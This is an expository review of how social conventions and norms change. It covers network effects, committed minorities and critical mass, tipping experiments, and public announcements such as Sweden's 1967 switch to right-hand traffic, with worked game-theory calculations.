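Some experimental evidence suggests that people adopt an innovation faster when they can see choices beyond those of their own contacts. In *Indirect social influence and diffusion of innovations*, an innovation reached about 60 per cent of participants in roughly a fifth of the steps when they could also see the choices of people who were socially close but not connected to them. The time to reach 80 per cent fell more than tenfold. This supports the idea that information from beyond one's partners matters, but does not show that people were copying high earners. Outside a laboratory, earnings are much harder to see than choices,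 and a person who sees that strangers use B but not how well they do has no reason to copy them for their earnings.

### When small groups move together

The four colleagues who were stuck with A could have agreed to switch. Newton and Angus (2013), in *Coalitions, tipping points and the speed of evolution*, add this possibility to games like Game 1 by occasionally letting a few connected people change their choices together if it benefits them. On some networks, these joint changes greatly delay the arrival of the better convention, even though everybody prefers it.

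Suppose first that everyone uses A. If the four colleagues move to B together, each earns an average of 0.75 × 3 = 2.25 per partner instead of 2. The group that would have blocked B therefore becomes the first to adopt it. Newton and Angus call this a reforming effect.

The ability to agree on a joint switch can lead a group to abandon the better convention before it spreads, which Newton and Angus call a conservative effect. Suppose the members of a group have only half of their ties inside it, and a run of errors has led them all to use B while everyone outside uses A. Each earns an average of 1.5 per partner and would earn 1 by going back to A alone. If each decided separately, they would therefore stay with B and could help to convert others later. But they each earn 2 if they go back together, so they agree to return to A.

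In Game 1, a group with between 40 and about 67 per cent of its members' ties inside it can keep B when people act alone but gives it up when they act together. Above 67 per cent, acting together favours B. A higher payoff from B lowers that upper limit. If matching on B paid more than 4, the group with half its ties inside would leave A together instead of going back to it. A small rise in the payoff can therefore make cooperation within small groups help B instead of blocking it. Newton and Angus found both effects in simulations on real networks of co-authors, colleagues and Facebook friends. They also prove that the conservative effect cannot occur on the ring or where everyone meets everyone, the easiest networks to analyse, because the two conventions never stably coexist there.

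People may also be able to change whom they deal with. Weidenholzer describes models in which people can move between places as well as choose an option. In Game 2, an A-user then no longer pulls neighbours back to A, because the neighbours can move to a place where people use B. The places that use A empty out. But if some people cannot move, they may keep using A, in which case both conventions survive.

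### A naming experiment that seems to say the opposite

In these models, local contact mostly helps a new convention spread, at least if the convention is risk-dominant. Centola and Baronchelli (2015), in *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions*, found that it prevented agreement. They recruited people online and showed every member of a group the same photograph of a face. In each round, two connected people typed a name for it at the same time without seeing the other's choice. Both gained 50 cents if the names matched and lost 25 cents if they did not, though nobody's total could fall below zero. Participants saw only their own and their partner's choices, did not know how large the group was, and were not paid for agreement across the whole group.

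The experiment compared three types of network. In the first, people sat on a ring and had four nearby partners. In the second, they had four partners chosen at random. In the third, anyone could be paired with anyone. The researchers ran groups of 24 and then 48 on all three networks, and one group of 96 on the third. The games averaged about 30 rounds.

| Groups of 24 | Matches between partners | Names across the group |
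|---|---|---|
| Ring, 4 partners | Up to 50 per cent by round 4, no more than 75 per cent after round 25 | Several local names, none used by more than 45 per cent |
| Random, 4 partners | No more than 75 per cent after round 25 | Several local names survived |
| Anyone with anyone | Low at first, later 100 per cent | One name, used by over 60 per cent by round 12 and by all between rounds 20 and 22 |

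The groups of 48 showed the same pattern, and the group of 96 agreed on one name in about the same time as the groups of 24. To check whether some names were simply more popular from the start, the researchers ran more games in which participants chose from ten names in random order. The results were indistinguishable.

On the ring, people quickly agreed with their neighbours and then had little reason to change. Where anyone could meet anyone, early agreements kept breaking down when people met someone using another name, until one name became more common than the rest. Centola and Baronchelli note that this contrasts with earlier work on how fast conventions spread. They explain that the earlier models have two options with different payoffs, while participants in their experiment could invent any number of equally good names.

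The explanation is convincing because in both situations a cluster protects whatever its members agree on. When everybody already uses A, the difficulty is getting B established, and a cluster can protect B while it is still rare. The difficulty is different when everybody starts with their own name for something, because all but one of the names must disappear and clusters also preserve the losing ones.

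Whether the border between two groups moves also depends on the payoffs. In Game 1 on a ring with two neighbours, the person at the border has one partner of each kind and always does better with B, so B spreads steadily. With two equally good names, the threshold share is 0.5 and the person at the border has no reason to prefer either. The border then stays put or moves back and forth at random, in which case it needs about a hundred moves to travel ten places. Similarly, Morris found that two options with exactly equal payoffs can always coexist on networks where the number of people within reach grows slowly with each step.

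The experiment stopped after about 30 rounds, so the local groups might eventually have agreed. It also had no version in which an established name competed with a better-paying rival, which would have tested the explanation directly. Becker's simulations come closer to connecting the two cases, because the options differ in value but no convention exists at the start. In these simulations, dense networks were fast and likely to choose the best option. Regular grids also reached the best option in more than 99 per cent of runs. So a dense network can be good at choosing a first convention but very bad at replacing it later.

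In a third kind of process, people hold opinions on a continuous scale and move towards the average of their partners' opinions. An opinion can then spread without first becoming established in one part of the network. *Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks* (2012) points out that good connections across the whole network speed agreement in this process, although they delay the spread of a new option in a two-option coordination game. The best network for spreading a practice therefore depends on whether the practice is replacing an established one, is competing with many other new ones, or can be adopted by degrees.

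### People with many ties

If everyone else in a group deals only with one central person, they all do best by matching that person's choice, whether it is A or B. Real networks are less extreme, but some people have many more ties than others. When a well-connected person adopts B, many people gain a B-partner at once, which can help B spread. The usual advice to reformers is therefore to persuade well-connected people first.

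People with many ties are also hard to convert by ordinary contact. In Game 1, a person with two partners needs one of them to use B before switching, while a person with 100 partners needs more than 40. *Diffusion and Cascading Behavior in Random Networks* (2010) finds that a new convention cannot spread far in a network with too few connections, but that in a highly connected network, the people with many ties keep the old convention and limit the new one's spread.

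In Becker's simulations of several competing options, concentrating ties on fewer people brought faster agreement but made the best option less likely to win. Its success rate fell from 70 per cent in evenly connected networks to about 15 per cent in the most centralised ones, with the average kept at 20 ties per person.

In the centralised networks, the winning option started with a well-connected person more often than the number of such people would predict, and winning options that started with them had lower payoffs. A central person's option reaches many others before they have seen the alternatives, and it then has the advantage of being common. The best option could still win, but it had to be better by a larger margin. Speed alone does not explain the poorer choices in these networks, since dense networks without central people were also fast and still chose well.

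In these simulations, the central people received their options at random. If well-connected people are also better informed, they might start with better options, and concentrating ties on them would do less harm. But a reformer who persuades a central person to adopt something should be fairly sure it is the best option available, because the same influence that spreads it will make it hard for a better one to replace it.

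## How large a committed minority must be

Reformers who cannot win over a central person may still succeed with a committed minority, people who use B whatever the others do. Members of this minority lose out when they meet A-users, but each meeting gives the A-user some reason to consider B. The smallest such minority that can overturn an established convention is called the critical mass. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) report in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* that earlier estimates ranged from 10 to 40 per cent of the population.

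These percentages are critical masses, which are easy to confuse with two other shares. The critical mass includes only committed people, who never give up B, and not those they win over. The threshold share, p*, is the share of B users above which a person does better by switching to B. The take-off share is the share of the whole population, committed or not, that must be using B before its use grows by itself. In one version of Game 1, the critical mass is 14 per cent, the threshold share 40 per cent and the take-off share 31 per cent.

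### A calculation for Game 1

Suppose that a large population plays Game 1 and anyone can meet anyone. A fraction C of the people are committed to B. The others remember what their last three partners chose and pick the option that would have done best against those choices. At the start, they remember only A.

B is the better choice for somebody who remembers at least two B's, since one third is below the threshold of 0.4 and two thirds is above it. If a share r of all current choices are B, the chance of remembering two or three B's is

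Φ(r) = 3r² − 2r³

Committed people always choose B and the others do so with probability Φ(r), so the share of B can settle only where

r = C + (1 − C)Φ(r)

Wyse and Foxall (2024), in *Opinion response functions are key to understanding tipping of social conventions*, derive this equation for two equally good options. It also works for Game 1 if Φ reflects the 0.4 threshold. With 5 per cent committed, B settles at about 6 per cent of choices, so the minority has won over hardly anyone. To find the critical mass, solve the equation for C:

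C = r(1 − 2r) / ((1 − r)(1 + 2r))

The right-hand side reaches its maximum of 1/9 at r = 1/4. If more than about 11 per cent are committed, B therefore keeps spreading until everybody uses it. With 12 per cent committed, B spreads slowly until it passes about a quarter of all choices, and much faster after that.

A minority this small can win because people judge from small samples. When 11 per cent of choices are B, about 3 per cent of the others happen to remember two B's out of three. They switch, which makes such samples a little more common for everybody else. Longer memories make lucky samples rarer, as the same calculation shows for other cases:

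| Partners remembered | Game 1 (p* = 0.4) | Equally good options (p* = 0.5) | Game 2 (p* = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11% | 11% | 11% |
| 12 | 14% | 24% | 38% |
| 100 | 29% | 39% | 49% |

When people remember three partners, they need to have met two B's before they choose B in any of the games, so the critical mass is the same in all of them. As memories lengthen, the critical mass approaches the threshold share, though not smoothly. In Game 1, people who remember four partners still need only two B's, and a committed minority of 5 per cent is enough.

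The take-off share matters when something other than the minority brings in new users. If people in Game 1 remember 12 partners and nobody is committed, B grows by itself once it exceeds 31 per cent of choices. If 10 per cent are committed, which is too few to win unaided, the take-off share falls to 26 per cent. A temporary surge past that point can tip the population to B if it lasts long enough to change what people remember. In *Tipping to Climate Action*, Wyse, Foxall and Tyson (2025) build a model in which extreme weather can provide the surge. They mostly chose its parameters so that about half the runs would tip, so the model illustrates the mechanism but is little evidence of how likely such a change is.

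### Where the 10 per cent figure comes from

The best-known low estimate comes from Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2011), in *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities*. In their version of the naming game, a person can hold the old name, the new name or both. A randomly chosen speaker says one of the names they hold to a randomly chosen listener. If the listener already holds that name, both forget any other name. If not, the listener adds it.

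In a large, fully mixed population, the critical size of the committed minority is 9.8 per cent. Just below that size, about 65 per cent of people still hold only the old name. The time to full agreement grows only logarithmically with the population's size when the minority is above the critical size, but exponentially when it is below, so a large population with too small a minority will in practice keep the old name.

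These rules favor the minority. Somebody who listens to two committed people in a row learns the new name and then forgets the old one, even if they had heard the old one a thousand times before. People who hold both names pick one at random, even if nearly everyone around them uses the old one. There are no payoffs, so nobody loses anything by a mismatch. Xie and colleagues therefore recommend the model for cases where people lose little by changing or change without thinking about it.

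People in the naming game have, in effect, very short memories, and its critical mass of 9.8 per cent is close to the 11 per cent for people who remember three partners. Wyse and Foxall find a critical mass between 7 and 8 per cent under a similar rule, in which undecided people adopt whatever they hear next. In *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention* (2021), the range of conditions in which a committed minority converts everybody narrows as the groups people meet in grow from two to five, and widens again in larger groups.

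### The experiment behind the 25 per cent figure

Centola and colleagues put 194 people recruited online into ten groups of 20 to 30. Randomly matched partners played the face-naming game from Centola and Baronchelli's experiment, this time gaining 10 cents for a match and losing 10 cents for a mismatch. Once a group had settled on a name, a few confederates secretly working for the researchers all began typing the same new name and stuck to it.

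In five groups the confederates made up less than 25 per cent of the population, and all five kept the old name. On average, only 6 per cent of the other members were using the new name at the end. In the other five groups the confederates made up 25 to 31 per cent, and most of the other members in each group switched to the new name. Minorities of 25 to 27 per cent converted between 72 and 100 per cent of the other members, and a minority of 31 per cent converted all of them. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate was enough to change the outcome.

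Centola and colleagues had predicted a critical mass of about 25 per cent. In their model, people use the name they have heard most often in their last M interactions. Data from earlier games suggested an M of about 12, which gives a critical mass of 24.2 per cent. The model correctly predicted about 80 per cent of individual choices in the new experiment.

In the same model, the critical mass is about 40 per cent if people remember 100 interactions, and less than 10 per cent if the new name pays twice as much as the old one. If the old name pays twice as much, the method used for the table above gives about 43 per cent. Centola and colleagues write that 25 per cent is not a universal value, but people who quote the figure often leave this out.

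The experiment is good evidence that a minority can overturn a convention without any special power, and that a slightly larger minority can do much better. It is weaker evidence for the exact figure, because there were only ten groups, none had a minority between 21 and 25 per cent, and trials lasted only about 45 rounds on average. In the model, minorities of anywhere from 20 to 30 per cent can succeed or fail by chance in groups this small and over so short a time.

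Some of the minorities that failed might have won with more time. Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026), in *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*, simulated committed people who move around a network by swapping places with their neighbours. In most settings the whole population eventually followed them, so the researchers predicted how long this took. More movement by the committed people shortened the time most. Whether a small minority is large enough may therefore depend on how long it can keep going.

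### Groups that kept a harmful norm

In the naming experiment, neither name was better, and the researchers supplied the committed people. In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (2020), Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler asked whether groups would abandon a norm by themselves once it had become harmful. They studied 1,020 students in 54 groups, most with 20 members.

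In each period, group members were paired at random and each chose blue or green. Partners who chose different colours each paid a penalty, which was larger the more people in the group had chosen the other colour. Everybody earned more from blue at first, so blue became the norm. Then, one by one and at random, members began to earn more from green, until nearly all did, as everyone had known would happen.

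Let q be the share of the group choosing green, b the extra earnings from green, and k the largest possible penalty. Suppose the penalty is k times the share of people who chose the other colour. A person who chooses green meets a blue partner with probability 1 − q and then pays k(1 − q), an average loss of k(1 − q)². A person who chooses blue loses kq² on average. Green is better when b exceeds the difference, k(1 − 2q), which gives

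q > 0.5 − 0.5 × b/k

Andreoni and colleagues call the right-hand side the tipping threshold. They varied it through b and k, and also tried other measures while holding it at 43 per cent. Because it is a threshold share, it is not directly comparable with the 25 per cent of confederates in the naming experiment.

| What the researchers changed | Tipping threshold | Groups that moved to green |
|---|---|---|
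| Nothing (baseline) | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Higher benefit from green | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Lower penalty | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Members set the penalty | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |
| Poll of preferences | 43% | 5 of 6 |
| Public information about preferences | 43% | 4 of 6 |
| Smaller groups | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Reward for early leaders | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Faster feedback | 43% | 1 of 6 |

In the baseline groups, the share choosing green never passed 20 per cent, although by the end nearly everyone would have gained if the group had switched together. Members who could set the penalty made matters worse by raising it over time, especially after losing money in a mismatch.

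To explain why a 30 per cent threshold is so much easier to reach than a 43 per cent one, Andreoni and colleagues assume that people differ in how many rounds sooner they think the group will change if they switch now. Somebody who expects to make a large difference may be willing to go first. By their formula, a person facing the 43 per cent threshold would switch alone only if they expected to bring the change forward by more than six rounds. At 30 per cent, one and a half rounds would be enough. Given the beliefs the researchers estimated, about 1 in 100 people would go first at the 43 per cent threshold and more than half would at 30 per cent.

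Their model predicts that change becomes unlikely once the threshold passes about 35 per cent. It correctly predicted the outcome for 23 of the 24 groups in the first four rows of the table. This is weaker evidence than it seems because the researchers estimated people's beliefs from the same experiment, but the model also predicted well for groups left out of the estimation.

The poll and the public information worked without changing payoffs. (The researchers' later summary, *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change*, counts ten successes from these two measures instead of nine.) Members already knew how preferences were shifting, so they could have learned little about what the others wanted. More likely, the announcement gave them a reason to expect others to act on it at the same time. With faster feedback, the pioneers mostly learned that they were alone. Rewards for leaders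 produced more pioneers but not always followers. Most pioneers in the experiment would have earned more if everybody had stayed with blue.

### When people differ

The calculations for Game 1 give every uncommitted person the same payoffs. *Tipping pro-environmental norm diffusion at scale* warns that this assumption can make tipping look too easy. Imagine a village of 100 people, of whom 30 are open to change and will adopt a new practice once 20 others have. The other 70 are reluctant and will adopt it only once 60 others have. A campaign can persuade 30 people directly. If it persuades the 30 who are open to change, adoption stops at 30, because the rest need to see 60 adopters first. If it persuades 30 of the reluctant people, the open ones follow, bringing the total to 60, and then the remaining 40 adopt the practice too.

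Efferson, Vogt and Fehr (2020), in *The promise and the peril of using social influence*, consider this problem for campaigns against harmful traditions. According to a summary of the paper, they advise against targeting people who are amenable to change. The village example shows why that can work, but it assumes that reluctant people cost no more to persuade. If the same money could persuade only ten reluctant people, the campaign would do better to target the 30 amenable ones, even though the change would then spread no further.

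Group identity can stop the spread altogether. Suppose that people in Game 1 see A as a badge of their own group and get an extra e from using it, whoever they meet. B then pays only when its share exceeds

(2 + e) / 5

With e = 1, the threshold share is 0.6, as in Game 2, and for people who remember 12 partners the critical mass rises from 14 to 38 per cent. With e = 3, nobody switches even if everyone else uses B. Unlike a penalty imposed by A-users, attachment to one's own group need not fade as B spreads, and it may even grow if outsiders promote B. The University of Lausanne's *Changing behavior*, which summarises the work of Efferson and colleagues, notes that people from an outgroup find it particularly difficult to pass on a new behaviour. It recommends studying how attitudes vary within and between groups before relying on social influence.

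Real activists also differ from confederates. The confederates in the naming experiment started together, never wavered and had nothing to lose, and the other players could not pick them out. Activists may tire or give in to pressure, and their neighbours usually know who they are. In the models reviewed in *Network resilience* (2020), the critical mass is larger when contact with people who hold the opposing view can weaken commitment. But activists can explain themselves, organise a poll or choose whom to approach, none of which the confederates could do. The experiment therefore sets neither an upper nor a lower limit on how many activists a real campaign needs.

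### Going by way of an intermediate practice

A group may need no committed minority if it can change in two smaller steps. In *A stepping stone approach to norm transitions*, Gulesci, Jindani and colleagues (2025) study when a mildly harmful practice helps people leave a very harmful one, and when it becomes the new norm. La Ferrara (2025), who worked on the study, sets out the conditions by comparing a practice's value to a person with the social penalty for not doing what everyone else does.

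In an invented example, the harmful practice is worth 0 to each person, the intermediate one 2 and the harmless one 4. While everybody follows the harmful practice, disapproval lowers a person's payoff by 1 for moving to the intermediate practice and by 5 for moving straight to the harmless one. A person acting alone gains 1 from the small step and would lose 1 from the large one, so people take the small step. Once everybody has taken it, if disapproval lowers the payoff from moving to the harmless practice by only 1, that move yields 4 − 1 = 3, which is more than 2, and everybody moves again.

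Now suppose the intermediate practice is worth 3.5. People adopt it even more readily, but they stay there because moving on still yields only 3. Making the intermediate practice safer can therefore prevent the last step, although people are still much better off than at the start. For a stepping stone to work, the social cost of the direct move must also exceed the combined costs of the two smaller moves, as 5 exceeds 1 + 1 here.

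Gulesci and colleagues find that the milder form of genital cutting, which has almost completely replaced infibulation in Somalia, may become the new norm there. A committed minority that wants to end cutting would then have to overturn this second convention, which parents have less reason to abandon.

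## Influences that reach everyone at once

A government, a school system or a broadcaster can reach a whole population within days, regardless of who interacts with whom, whereas a committed minority has to win people over one interaction at a time. These institutions can change what people gain from each convention, what they expect others to do, or which convention they like for its own sake.

### Three routes to a new convention

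The first route is through payoffs. Suppose the government in Game 1 fines people f every time they use A, whoever they meet. A then yields 2(1 − p) − f on average and B still yields 3p, so B is the better choice when

p > 0.4 − f/5

A fine of 1 for using A halves the threshold share to 0.2. If everybody uses A, that fine alone won't make anyone switch, because the share of B-users is still zero. A fine above 2 makes B the better choice even for somebody whose partners all use A. A subsidy for using B changes the threshold by the same amount, but it costs more as people switch, while if a fine works, soon nobody pays it. The government can end either measure once everyone uses B, because going back to A alone would cut a person's payoff from 3 to 0.

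A fine can also create a coordination game where there was none. Acemoglu and Jackson (2015), in *History, Expectations, and Leadership in the Evolution of Social Norms*, give the example of police officers who work in pairs. Suppose a corrupt officer gets 4 with a corrupt partner and 1 with an honest one, while an honest officer gets 0 with either. Officers then do better by being corrupt, whatever their partners do. An expected fine of 2 lowers the corrupt officer's payoffs to 2 and −1, so honesty becomes the better choice once more than two thirds of partners are honest. Either corruption or honesty can therefore persist under the same law. Corruption is payoff-dominant here only because the payoffs exclude effects on the public.

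The second route is through expectations. A government might announce that everyone will use B from 1 March, without attaching a fine. This leaves the threshold in Game 1 unchanged, but if people expect more than 40 per cent of their partners to comply, they do best by complying too, which makes the expectation come true. In Game 2 they would have to expect more than 60 per cent. A fine too small to achieve anything alone can still help an announcement. With a fine of 1 in Game 1, people need only expect more than 20 per cent of their partners to comply.

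The third route is to teach many people the same preference. If schooling gives somebody an extra benefit e from using B, whoever they meet, that person's threshold falls to 0.4 − e/5, just as with a subsidy. But the preference lasts after the lessons stop, and only those who took the lessons have it. With e above 2, they use B even when nobody else does, so a school can produce a committed minority. In a fully mixed population where everyone else responds to the true share of B-users, the others keep A if 30 per cent learn to like B this much, but switch to B if 45 per cent do.

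A single measure may influence people in more than one way. A textbook can teach students to prefer one convention, and students can also infer from it what other readers of the same book are likely to use.

### Why a public message differs from a private one

Suppose a government writes to everybody in Game 1, asking them to use B from Monday. If each person thinks that only 30 per cent of the others got a letter, nobody switches, although everyone got one. Nobody switches either if each person knows that everyone got a letter but thinks the others believe that only 30 per cent did, because each then expects the others to stay with A. Doubts about what others think other people know can have the same effect.

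People who hear an announcement in the town square can see everyone else there listening. Each person therefore knows that the others heard it, and that the others know this too. The political scientist Michael Chwe argued in *Rational Ritual* (2001) that public ceremonies and mass media help people coordinate by creating this kind of common knowledge. But people can all know about an announcement and still expect one another to ignore it.

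Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, study people who each want to choose an action close to some unknown true value, but also close to what others choose. Everyone sees the same public signal, and each person also sees a private one. Let r be the weight that people put on matching others, and measure each signal's precision as one divided by the variance of its error. If people know nothing else, the weight they give to the public signal is

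(public precision) / (public precision + (1 − r) × private precision)

Someone who doesn't care about matching others gives equally precise public and private signals equal weight. When r, the weight placed on matching, is 0.8, the public signal gets 83 per cent of the weight because it is a better guide to what others will do. Angeletos and Pavan (2007), in *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information*, find the same increased sensitivity to public information in a broader class of games.

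The extra weight can do harm when the public signal is poor. If r = 0.75 and people's private information is four times as precise as an announcement, the announcement in Morris and Shin's model raises the average squared distance between people's actions and the truth by 25 per cent, compared with no announcement. If the announcement is as precise as the private information, it lowers that distance by 32 per cent. Svensson (2005), in a reply also titled *Social Value of Public Information*, argues that the model therefore supports openness, since official information is seldom so much worse than what individuals know. The model also assumes that the group as a whole gains nothing from matching. The group does gain in Game 1, which strengthens the case for a public announcement.

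### A radio drama in a Mexican village

Broadcasts are public, so it is hard to separate the effect of their content from the effect of knowing that others are listening. Arias (2019), in *How Does Media Influence Social Norms?*, tried to separate the two in San Bartolomé Quialana, a community of about 2,500 people in Oaxaca. In 2013 he worked with UNESCO on a 57-minute audio drama about a loving husband who becomes violent. The village loudspeaker broadcast it one Saturday evening, but hills blocked the sound from reaching part of the community.

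Arias invited randomly selected households within reach of the loudspeaker to listen together in a cafeteria. He gave randomly selected households outside its reach a CD to play at home. The staff who delivered the CDs hinted that few others, if any, had received one. Interviewers questioned 340 people over the following days. The effects in the table are differences from the group that received neither the broadcast nor a CD, adjusted for age, sex, education and distance from the town hall.

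| Group | People interviewed | Belief that the community sees violence against women as a serious problem | Signing a petition for a women's support group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invited to the meeting | 96 | +0.63 standard deviations | +16 percentage points |
| Loudspeaker only | 82 | +0.43 standard deviations | +1 point, no clear effect |
| Private CD | 59 | −0.14 standard deviations, no clear effect | −3 points, no clear effect |

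The CD seems to have changed little, even though its script said that citizens of Quialana believed beating women was wrong. The group was small, but the estimates are precise enough that the CD probably didn't change beliefs about the community as much as the meeting did.

The evidence for the broadcast is weaker because who could hear it depended on the hills, not on random assignment. Arias found no important differences between the two areas in housing and household data, but the areas may have differed in ways he did not measure. The comparison between the meeting and the loudspeaker alone is randomised, and it favours the meeting on the petition. However, only about a quarter of the invited households went. The invitation may have helped by telling people that others would be listening, or it may have led to conversations afterwards.

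The people invited to the meeting were also more pessimistic than the CD listeners about whether the next generation of men would be less violent. Arias suggests they may have learned how common violence was as well as how many people rejected it. Publicising a bad practice could therefore strengthen the expectation that others will continue it. The interviews could not show whether violence fell, and some people may only have learned which answers were acceptable.

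### A court ruling and what people thought others believed

An institution can also change expectations by taking a position. Margaret Tankard and Elizabeth Paluck studied this in *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage* (2017). Before the United States Supreme Court ruled on same-sex marriage, they told some participants that experts thought a favourable ruling very likely, and others that experts thought it very unlikely. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Supreme Court Ruling on Gay Marriage Changed Perception of Norms*, those who expected a favourable ruling thought the public was more accepting and were more accepting themselves.

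Tankard and Paluck then questioned another group repeatedly before and after the real ruling in June 2015. Perceived public support rose, but participants' own opinions did not reliably change. According to Behavioral Scientist's *The Supreme Court Overturned Roe. Will Americans’ Views Toward Abortion Change?*, perceptions changed immediately after the ruling among both liberals and conservatives.

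A norm can spread through changed expectations even if personal opinions stay the same. But Tankard and Paluck measured perceptions, so their study does not show that anyone behaved differently. The real ruling also reached the whole country, which left no unexposed group for comparison. News coverage or public celebrations could have changed perceptions as much as the judges' authority did. The first experiment avoids this problem, although its participants read only a forecast of the ruling.

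Personal attitudes may respond more to local decisions. The McGill Reporter's *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced anti-gay bias in U.S* describes a study in which anti-gay bias fell more sharply in states that had legalised same-sex marriage locally. Those states may already have differed from the others, so the law may not have caused the whole difference.

### Two changes on a fixed date

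Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right at 5 a.m. on Sunday 3 September 1967. In a 1955 referendum, 83 per cent of voters had chosen to stay on the left, but parliament decided on the change in 1963. Workers altered some 360,000 road signs. The authorities kept most private traffic off the roads that night, and the remaining vehicles had to stop at 4.50 a.m., cross to the other side and wait there until 5.

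Drivers had good reason to believe the change would happen. The law applied to everyone, the police would enforce it, and for months people could see new signs and rebuilt junctions that would have been useless if traffic had stayed on the left. A long publicity campaign had also made the date common knowledge. Even a driver who still preferred the left had no reason to keep to it once everyone else was about to switch.

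Railways in the southern United States changed their gauge, the distance between the rails, although no law required it. Most southern lines had rails five feet apart, while the usual northern gauge was 4 feet 8½ inches, so wagons crossing between the two networks needed new wheels, or their goods had to be moved to other wagons. In February 1886, the southern companies agreed in Atlanta to adopt a gauge of 4 feet 9 inches, which was close enough to the northern gauge for northern trains to use. On 31 May and 1 June, their crews moved one rail inwards by three inches along more than 11,000 miles of track.

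This agreement was credible because only a few dozen companies had to trust one another, and they already did business together. In the weeks before the change, each could see its neighbours putting in spikes for the new position, removing many of the old ones, and altering engines and wagons. A company that kept the wide gauge would have cut itself off from its neighbours as well as from the North. Two large lines, the Illinois Central and the Mobile and Ohio, had already converted, which gave their rivals another reason to follow.

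Both changes were unusually suited to a fixed date, because a mismatch on a road or railway causes serious problems immediately, whereas text in the old spelling is still easy to read after a spelling reform. Successful switches are also easier to remember than announcements that nobody followed, so these two cases are weak evidence of how often announcements work.

### How a public decision can favour the worse convention

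Agreeing on a date does not ensure that people choose the best option. The southern railways chose a gauge compatible with the North's because the North already used it. In Britain, trains on Isambard Kingdom Brunel's seven-foot gauge performed better in official trials in the 1840s. But the Gauge Act of 1846 required most new passenger lines to use the narrower gauge, which had far more track. Whether that was a mistake is debatable, because wider lines cost more to build, but each new mile of narrow track made a later change more expensive.

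In Game 1, a government might make A compulsory before anybody knew about B, with a fine of 3 for each use of B. The fine would raise the threshold share for B from 0.4 to 1, so nobody could gain by switching to B. If the government later repealed the fine, the threshold would return to 0.4, but everyone would still be using A and nobody would gain by switching alone. A school that taught A could have the same lasting effect.

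One well-known person can have a similar effect. In Acemoglu and Jackson's model, each generation is one person, who makes a single choice, High or Low, that applies to dealings with both the previous generation and the next. High gives a payoff of 3 if the other person also chooses High and −2 if not, while Low gives 0. The threshold is therefore 0.4, as in Game 1. People get only a vague signal of what the previous person did, but a few people are prominent, meaning that every later generation sees their choice.

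Suppose that a prominent person chose Low and the next person knows this. Suppose also that 5 per cent of people always choose High, 5 per cent always choose Low, and people give 80 per cent of the weight to their dealings with the older generation. Even if the following generation is 95 per cent likely to choose High, the next person's weighted chance of meeting High is only 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19, so this person chooses Low too.

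The person after that might get an encouraging signal. Say that the clearest sign of High is three times as likely after High as after Low. Seeing it raises the chance that the previous person chose High from 5 to about 14 per cent. The weighted chance of meeting High is then at most

0.8 × 0.136 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.30

which is still below 0.4. Everyone who is free to choose therefore picks Low, and does so until another prominent person happens to be one of the 5 per cent who always choose High. Had the first prominent person chosen High, the same calculation would give at least 0.88 after even the most discouraging signal, and High would have lasted instead.

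A prominent person can sometimes break the Low norm deliberately. In this example, Acemoglu and Jackson's results imply that if the threshold were slightly below 0.30, ordinary people would stay with Low but a prominent person with an encouraging signal would choose High. The prominent person knows that the next generation will certainly see the choice and will know that later generations can see it too. Acemoglu and Jackson give the example of Nelson Mandela, who in 1995 wore the jersey of South Africa's rugby team, long a symbol of apartheid, when he presented the team with the World Cup trophy.

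The influence of a prominent person's good example can also fade over time. For some thresholds, the person who comes just after a prominent person who chose High knows about that choice and also chooses High. The next person sees only an unclear signal of the previous choice and may choose Low if the signal suggests Low. Each later person has more reason to doubt that the one before chose High, so High becomes less common until another prominent person appears. The model explains how leadership could work, but Mandela's case does not test it, since much else was changing in South Africa at the time. People can also be prominent only within a small circle, as when physicists writing a joint paper adopt a senior coauthor's sign conventions.

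### When neighbours and a shared signal disagree

A global influence can make a local group's convention harder to sustain without changing the group's ties. The four colleagues who kept A in Game 1 while everyone else used B had three quarters of their ties inside the group. With a fine of 1 for using A, each would earn 0.75 × 2 − 1 = 0.5 per partner by staying with A and 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 by switching alone. To keep using A despite the fine, a group would need more than 80 per cent of its ties inside the group, compared with 60 per cent without the fine.

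The network can also affect how people respond to information. In *Expectations, Networks, and Conventions*, Golub and Morris (2020) study choices on a continuous scale, as Morris and Shin do, but let people care more about matching some partners than others. As the wish to match comes to dominate, everyone's choice approaches a single value. If people have the same information but interpret it differently, that value is an average of their opinions, weighted by how central each person is in the network.

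Three market traders must choose an opening hour. Ann and Carol deal only with Bob, and he deals equally with both. Bob thinks eight o'clock is best, and the other two think ten. Bob's opinion carries half the weight, so they settle on nine. His opinion would still carry half the weight if a hundred traders dealt only with him.

If people instead start with the same belief and then receive private information, the network no longer matters, and the convention approaches the original shared belief. Suppose every trader learned from the same handbook that eight o'clock was the best time to open, and later privately found good but imperfect evidence for ten. If matching matters enough, they all open at eight, because none of them can rely on the others to act on the new evidence. Publishing the evidence would let them switch to ten together.

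Golub and Morris also find what they call a "tyranny of the least-informed". If people start with different beliefs and then all receive accurate private information, but one person's is much less accurate than the rest, the convention approaches that person's starting belief. The others now rely almost entirely on their evidence, but they still have to allow for the one who relies on a starting belief. This result requires people to reason many steps ahead about one another's expectations, so it is best read as a limiting case.

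De Domenico, Caccioli and Livan (2025), in *Peer influence breaks ergodicity in an opinion dynamics model with external information*, use much simpler people, who choose between two options after seeing what others did last and a signal that everyone shares. Let c be the weight on agreeing with others. If everyone uses option 0 and the signal favours option 1, switching pays 1 − c and staying pays c − (1 − c), or 2c − 1. Switching is better when

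1 − c > 2c − 1

which means that c must be below two thirds. In simulations where people almost always picked the higher payoff, the change came at about 0.69. Below that value, the population followed the signal back and forth. Above it, the population stayed with one option even if the signal usually favoured the other.

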